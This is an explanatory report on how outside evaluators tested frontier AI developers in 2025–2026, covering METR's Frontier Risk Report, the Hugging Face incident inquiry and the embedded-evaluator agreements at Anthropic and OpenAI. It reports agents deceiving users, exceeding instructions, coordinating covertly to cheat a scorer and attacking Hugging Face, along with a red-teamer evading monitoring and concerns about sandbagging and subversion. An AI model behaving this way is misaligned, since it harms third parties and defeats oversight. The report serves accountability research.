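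OpenAI sometimes asked outsiders to check its methods instead of running their own tests. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them itself to see whether a criminal could make them dangerous. It sent its methods and results to outside reviewers over several weeks and changed parts of the process on their advice. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment and expertise to run such experiments. That is a fair reason, but the arrangement meant that the reviewers worked from evidence OpenAI had produced.

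For biological risks, OpenAI also invited individual experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only version of GPT-5. The experts rated how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves, and OpenAI included the exercise in its assessment.

METR had less information than this when it tested OpenAI's o3 in spring 2025. It warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had "limited access to information about the model". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, quotes these caveats to argue that European regulators need access to weights and infrastructure. The caveats support just as well the more modest conclusion that OpenAI could have told METR more about o3 without handing over any weights.

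### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, API credits or both. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it on principle.

METR is one of the evaluators that take no money from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies on donations, mostly from foundations and wealthy individuals. UK AISI also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

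The free use is worth a lot. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the investigators used about $400,000 of API credits in six days at OpenAI. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than that to provide, and METR cannot pay salaries with them, but losing them would still matter to METR.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that Apollo's income in 2024 came from foundations, donors, and commercial contracts with customers such as governments and frontier AI companies. Apollo did not say which companies paid it or how much. At the time, it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. It kept about nine months of spending in reserve, and its leaders complained that fundraising took up a lot of their time.

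In January 2026 Apollo announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its work was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. It raised money from investors and began building products that monitor AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It would continue to evaluate frontier developers' models, and philanthropy would still pay for part of its research.

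This gives Apollo a more serious conflict of interest than a fee for a single test would. Apollo intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, so it may end up selling monitoring tools to a developer whose models it also evaluates. A harsh report could then lose Apollo a customer. But product sales also make Apollo less dependent on any one evaluation contract, and those sales depend partly on its scientific reputation.

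Apollo anticipated the problem and reserved one of its three board seats, and a second if the board grows to six, for directors who are independent of Apollo and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has publicly criticised its approach to safety. He is unlikely to be lenient with OpenAI, though he holds only one of the three seats.

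An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that the leading companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the first money coming from founding members of the Frontier Model Forum. The article calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. With such a fund, no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the money would still come from the companies as a group, and each could still refuse an evaluator access to its models.

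Refusing payment gives METR only limited independence, because it still needs developers to invite it back. METR could probably find another donor if it lost one, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model.

### How long the tests lasted

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release, while some testers of o3 were getting less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

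OpenAI's reply is plausible for existing tests, which better software may be able to run overnight. Automation helps less when a new model does something nobody expected, and the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 seem closer to that case.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, allowed little time. External evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about as short as the windows in the press reports. When Apollo Research advertised for an engineer in the winter of 2025, it described running evaluation campaigns on the major companies' models "every couple of weeks", but did not say how long each campaign lasted.

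Tests that are not attached to a launch avoid much of the pressure of a release date, and METR tried this in 2026.

### A common standard for evaluators

Each evaluator negotiates its own terms, which puts it in a weak position. If it insists on more time or a right to publish, the developer can turn to a less demanding evaluator. In response, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, produced a shared standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for outside tests.

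METR says on its *Careers* page that it contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, another standard on evaluation methods. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, has its own principles that build on AEF-1, and says it follows them in every assessment. It has done several assessments before a model's release, most recently for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A standard like this gives evaluators a shared reason to refuse inadequate terms. An evaluator that has publicly adopted it can tell a developer that certain terms are not negotiable, and readers can ask why another evaluator accepted less. But the standard binds only the evaluators that adopt it, so a developer can still hire one that has not, or do without outside testing.

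### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The assessment covered the companies as they were between 16 February and 16 March, regardless of what they were about to release. It could therefore include models that the companies were using only internally, which tests tied to product launches can miss. METR plans to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

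The procedure had several steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
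5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve it.

The last step was a gain for METR, because some earlier arrangements had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies could still protect their secrets, but they no longer controlled METR's conclusions.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case. As for means, the agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, such as rewriting a program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. As for motive, they often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*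 counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very robust. A large deployment could not have stayed hidden if a company had actively investigated, or survived a serious effort to shut the agents down. METR expected these findings to become less reassuring within months as the models improved.

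The inside information mattered most on the question of opportunity. A company can monitor its agents by reading their chains of thought only if the agents need to write down their reasoning to do anything difficult. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that information about the models' architecture settled this by showing that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. An outsider with ordinary access could have compared a model's scores with reasoning on and off, as METR also did on four benchmarks, but the results would only have suggested the answer.

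Other inside information was harder to verify. The companies said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could make the reasoning easy to read but still misleading. METR ran experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, but it relied partly on the companies' word about what they had done in training.

The report also gave the results of a separate exercise in which a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, an early form of the embedded evaluation that both Anthropic and OpenAI would promise that autumn. The researcher played a misbehaving AI and got past the company's monitoring with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes.

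METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that several interesting details were removed without a note.

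METR wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, which also affected the text. It pushed back only on the more serious redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety.

These concessions limit what readers can learn about the companies from the report. It names four, but another may have started and dropped out. Amazon, which had taken part in an earlier METR pilot, is not named. It may have declined, left partway or never been invited, and the option to withdraw silently was designed so that outsiders could not tell. Readers also cannot work out which of the four was most forthcoming, because METR avoided publishing information that would let them compare the companies.

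The same concessions made taking part much less risky for a company than an ordinary audit, because it could leave quietly, remove embarrassing details and count on not looking worse than its rivals. Still, companies risked leaks by showing an outsider their best unreleased models and those models' raw reasoning, and no law required them to do it. Their participation is better evidence of openness than a week of pre-launch testing under an approval right, but it is far from showing that they would accept any verdict.

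### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board. Many had impossible tasks, and they began to cooperate on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. Most of these agents were copies of an internal research model, but about one in twenty was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

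OpenAI brought in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The parties agreed on 29 July to limit the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had recently proposed for any such inquiry. They included which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

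The agreement left out some of the most important parts of METR's proposal. According to The Decoder, METR had wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to trace misbehaviour to its cause. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover the origin of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the company's plans to fix it. The investigators also could not query the internal model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it.

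The original plan allowed two days on site, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. METR describes how this grew to six days over three visits:

| Visit | Reason | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | Planned investigation | About 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | Questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and more experiments | The same transcripts, with higher limits on the use of AI for analysis |
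| 15–16 August | Gaps that the investigators had noted in their second draft | 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, partly overlapping with the earlier set |

During the first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned from the late transcripts that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. If they had seen only the first selection of transcripts, they would have misdescribed one of the central figures in the incident.

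They also checked how complete the larger set was. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A team can't make this check if the company chooses its sample, so the third visit gave them a way to test their coverage as well as more transcripts.

Even six days was too short for three people to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. OpenAI supplied the credits and, at their request, a version of the model without the usual cyber filters. The AI analysts made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive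 act without making that clear. The investigators noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading them, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the quotations left out. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states at the top of the report that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, the investigators made corrections and revised it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

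The public at least knew that there were redactions. During the same weeks, METR and Redwood were also running a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which they could not disclose redactions on their own, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI was thus giving the same evaluators different terms for different projects, so neither set of terms can be treated as its general policy.

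The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticizes the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry. It reports that OpenAI dictated them and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been misbehaving for two months. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later, so the criticism is close to accurate. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the two months in less depth. METR had not seen that report in advance and had no mandate to check it.

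The extra visits count in OpenAI's favour, since it could have stopped after two days. Its staff were still investigating the incident themselves, and nine of its researchers made time to talk to the outsiders in some depth. One term of the agreement may have encouraged OpenAI to continue. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, so if OpenAI had supplied no more data after the first visit, their report could have told readers how limited the access was.

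METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. In a footnote, it also admitted that the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their findings. OpenAI did not have to threaten them to get this caution, because they knew the next serious incident might be at a company that was free to keep them out.

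## What did Anthropic and OpenAI offer evaluators placed inside the company in late 2026?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were at OpenAI for a limited time, to answer seven questions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and host embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to some of its internal systems. Both companies had signed agreements by mid-November. METR got terms at Anthropic that came close to the promise. The other evaluators got less, and their terms differ so much that it is hard to tell from the word "embedded" what an evaluator can see or publish.

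### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with an employee's level of access. Reuters quotes him as saying that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman announced on 12 September that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

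"Employee-like" access could mean many things, because a company's lawyers and engineers see different systems. In October, METR sensibly defined it as access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under this definition, an outsider looking for deceptive behaviour would see roughly what the company's own deception researchers see, including the code that trains the model.

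OpenAI's language became more cautious within ten days. On 22 September it named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use), its most important safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents of misbehaviour by models. Under the principles, the two sides should agree in advance on the claims to be tested, and access should be "proportionate" within legal, security and intellectual property limits.

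Proportionate access can be much less than an employee has. Agreeing on the claims in advance also makes it harder to find problems nobody anticipated. Another principle gave the developer time to fix a problem before the evaluator published it. This is common practice in computer security, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but a long enough delay could keep a finding from the public until after a launch.

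In the same month, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the minimum terms for this kind of work. They asked that evaluators have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026), Apollo Research argued that testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, misses too much. A model can do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a tester cannot learn about those by sending prompts. Apollo's example was the Hugging Face attack, which mostly fits, because a test tied to a product launch would not have covered the internal model that carried out most of the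 attack. Apollo concluded that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's, though it accepted less seven weeks later.

### The negotiations of early October

As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and keeping an evaluator embedded at one developer out of the others until that work ended.

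Both measures would make leaks less likely but weaken the evaluation. An engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision to an outsider in front of a colleague. Exclusivity would be especially damaging for METR, since much of its knowledge comes from studying several developers.

Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that it usually redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

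Neither reply directly contradicts the Reuters report. Anthropic objected to a generalisation but confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI ruled out control over the full text, but not over a good part of it. But Reuters relied on unnamed people, who may have hoped that publicity would help one side of an unfinished negotiation. Companies also often start negotiations with demands that they expect to drop. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already changed by 8 October.

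If the account is right, it is still useful evidence of what the companies wanted. They gave up very little by publicly promising editorial independence in September, but when they had to decide privately three weeks later what to put in a contract, both first asked to keep control.

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She argued that without common standards or a law, a developer can use that access as leverage over what evaluators report.

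### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. NDTV reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. This is close to METR's definition of employee-like access, because it compares the evaluators with employees who do similar work. It is also a large expansion from earlier in the year, when a single METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring for the Frontier Risk Report.

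Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Readers can therefore learn that something was removed and that METR objects, which some of METR's earlier agreements would have prevented.

Accounts differ on whether the exceptions limit what METR can see or only what it can publish. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to the METR team. CNA describes these as areas for redaction, and mentions only "certain model architecture details". METR's conclusions can still take the architecture into account if the team can see it but not publish it. Having no access would be a serious loss, because METR needed that information for the Frontier Risk Report to judge whether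 monitoring chains of thought could work.

METR has said its report will disclose the scope, access and other limits of its work. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions. Neither press account mentions whether Anthropic agreed to private interviews.

### Anthropic's three tiers

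METR's terms are not Anthropic's standard terms. The company is developing three levels of access, and only the top one fits what Amodei promised:

1. At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. At the third, they have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

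SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the risk report Anthropic published in August. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

Anthropic justifies the approval right by saying it needs to build a working relationship with a new evaluator, which may misunderstand how its systems operate. That explanation fits SecureBio poorly, because SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and has tested unreleased models for other developers. One careless paragraph about biological weapons could do harm, but a redaction right would let Anthropic remove that paragraph without also letting the company block an unfavourable conclusion.

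The tiers also give a first-level evaluator such as SecureBio a reason to write cautiously, since it knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to promote it.

Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. The planned work includes testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. In mid-October Anthropic still described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

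### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns.

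The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

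On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and not to use their dismissal as a pretext for backing out.

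OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it. They said that they usually keep employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would resolve anything. They agreed with the letter that models need to stay open to monitoring, and said that OpenAI was finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

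Outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employer can have good legal and personal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal, but its silence makes the accusation impossible to test. The researchers have issued specific denials, but they too can choose what to leave out. OpenAI signed with METR and three others in November, so the worst fear in the letter did not come true.

The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, probably made OpenAI's staff more careful around evaluators. The person who had dealt most closely with METR was gone, and his former colleagues did not know which rule he had broken, if any. An evaluator who moves into the office after that may still hear very little from staff. The rules on conversations with staff are therefore among the most important parts of the agreements that OpenAI signed next.

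### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each can use "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include versions of models saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems, internal documents and conversations with staff.

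OpenAI had tried a form of embedded evaluation that summer, in a pilot review of its internal monitoring. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person for three weeks. CNA reports that the two saw code and documents and could talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The review produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public.

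The four November agreements share protocols on secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and disclosure periods before publication. They also include "cool-off periods", presumably to stop an evaluator's staff from moving straight to a rival. The agreements otherwise have little in common.

**Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it explains that they will look for "subversion", which means a model trying to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI has framed the work as a test of four claims, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

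1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

These are claims that something is absent, so establishing them takes a wide search. One clear case of a model sabotaging a safety tool would refute the third claim, but clean transcripts from a single month, however many, would not establish it for the year. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Within those limits, the access is fairly extensive. Apollo gets relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with the models' reasoning and rewards where available, and the ability to question versions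 of a model from partway through training. But a clean result would apply only to the models and periods Apollo examined.

OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, and the same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two planned reports. This rule may be hard to enforce, because the records that would embarrass OpenAI most may also describe how it trains its models, so it could often give a legitimate reason for withholding them.

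Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. After the October dismissals, the list of authorised employees has some value, because an engineer on it can talk to Apollo without wondering whether they will lose their job for doing so. But an engineer with a worry that OpenAI did not anticipate is probably not on the list, and has to let the company know before raising it.

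Apollo also cannot publish something it hears from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but Apollo can verify a claim independently only if it has access to the evidence, and the logs for that week may fall outside the agreed period.

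On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "narrowed" the pilot, and quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo's post describes a wider project covering training, evaluations and internal use, and it mentioned "scoped rules of access" from the start. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI read the agreement narrowly once the work began, or if Meinke was describing only the first stage. The quotation appears without context, so it is not enough to show that OpenAI cut back what it had signed. The article's claim that the terms fall below Apollo's standard is better supported, since Apollo had asked in September for access equivalent to an employee's.

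Mother Jones correctly lists OpenAI's grounds for withholding information from Apollo, but leaves out OpenAI's promise not to withhold information because it is unfavourable. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms of the four in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). This period includes Christmas and New Year, when some of the people they need may be away.

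Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. It also gets selected alignment tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It takes no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

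Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The arrangement is new in that Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Outsiders rarely hear about refusals, so these disclosures would let readers judge OpenAI by what it turned down.

Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, though Transluce can say whether these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also cannot publish any result about an internal-only model, which could remove the most important findings. Had these terms applied to the Hugging Face inquiry, a public report could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model behind most of the attack.

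The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. If OpenAI's managers do not resolve a dispute about access, Transluce can take it directly to the committee. Because the committee has authority over the company, it may be able to do more about a dangerous internal model than the public could. But it belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation, and if it does nothing, the public will not find out which findings it ignored.

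Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step and says both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access that they have not yet settled.

**METR** will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, which can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, along with transcripts and monitoring records. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities, which gives it more freedom than it had in the Hugging Face inquiry, where the questions were fixed.

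OpenAI chose the run that METR assessed and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In November, the two had only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

**Goodfire**'s role differs from the others'. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and its researchers will use their own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. They will monitor training runs, help to debug them and improve alignment. This could be white-box access to a closed model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had not found any external evaluator piloting such access.

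But Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements, and it will publish only some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is weaker as a check on OpenAI, because a consultant who helps fix a training run is poorly placed to tell the public that the run was badly managed.

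### The terms side by side

The companies' and evaluators' announcements, with the press reports on them, give the following picture:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also authorises staff contacts | OpenAI, which also approves each team member | OpenAI | OpenAI |
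| Model access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected public and unreleased models, with versions from training | A handful of models, at least one internal-only, with raw chain of thought | Sampled versions from one training run | Model internals |
| Internal information | Broad, without customer data or privileged material; limits on architecture | Relevant code, data, training records and monitoring | Selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | "Deep access", not defined |
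| Time | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Not stated; METR takes no money from AI companies | Not stated | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not stated; METR takes no money from AI companies | Not stated |
| Publication | No approval right; narrow redactions that METR can contest | Two reports, with redactions; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Not stated | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

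Anthropic gave one evaluator far broader access than OpenAI gave any of its four. The two companies are closer on publication terms. OpenAI lets Apollo and Transluce publish subject to redactions, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission. The terms for Apollo and Transluce improve on those of a year earlier, when OpenAI required written approval, but Transluce must still keep results from unreleased models secret.

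The table may overstate how restrictive OpenAI is compared with Anthropic, because Apollo and Transluce published the detailed terms of their access, while most public information about METR's placement at Anthropic comes from Anthropic's announcement. METR's first report may describe restrictions that aren't yet public.

### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Critics mostly welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected to the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that this matters because employees tell outside researchers what they are missing. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Researchers at Nightingale also thought that the limits on Apollo could prevent it from reaching a definite result.

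Korbak, by then a former employee, also objected. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account, he wrote that the programme contradicted Altman's pledge and treated auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks. Mowshowitz was more favourable. He thought OpenAI had picked credible partners for valuable work it was not forced to allow, but he agreed that the agreements did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which looked to him like a retreat.

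OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned to help the industry develop good practice. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

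The lack of an agreed standard in November helps explain why the details were hard to settle, but it explains less well why nearly all of them came out narrower than "employee-like". OpenAI had plenty of drafts to work from. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions for outside tests, more than 200 researchers had signed the September letter, and METR had made detailed proposals in October. Altman had also made his promise without waiting for a standard. Some caution is still reasonable in a first attempt, because a messaging archive holds private, legal and commercial matters as well as safety discussions. It is not public whether METR can read Anthropic's archive.

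METR's two placements offer the most direct comparison between the companies, because the evaluator is the same. Anthropic gave METR broad access a month before OpenAI confined it to one training run, which makes doubts about METR's competence or its ability to keep secrets a less likely reason for OpenAI's limits. But OpenAI had a reason for caution that Anthropic lacked in October, because by November METR already had six people working inside OpenAI's closest rival, a situation both companies had worried about in the negotiations. Separate METR teams for each company would largely address that worry, so if OpenAI refused to widen METR's access even with separate teams, that would be a sign of reluctance.

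## What did developers give through the NAIRR pilot?

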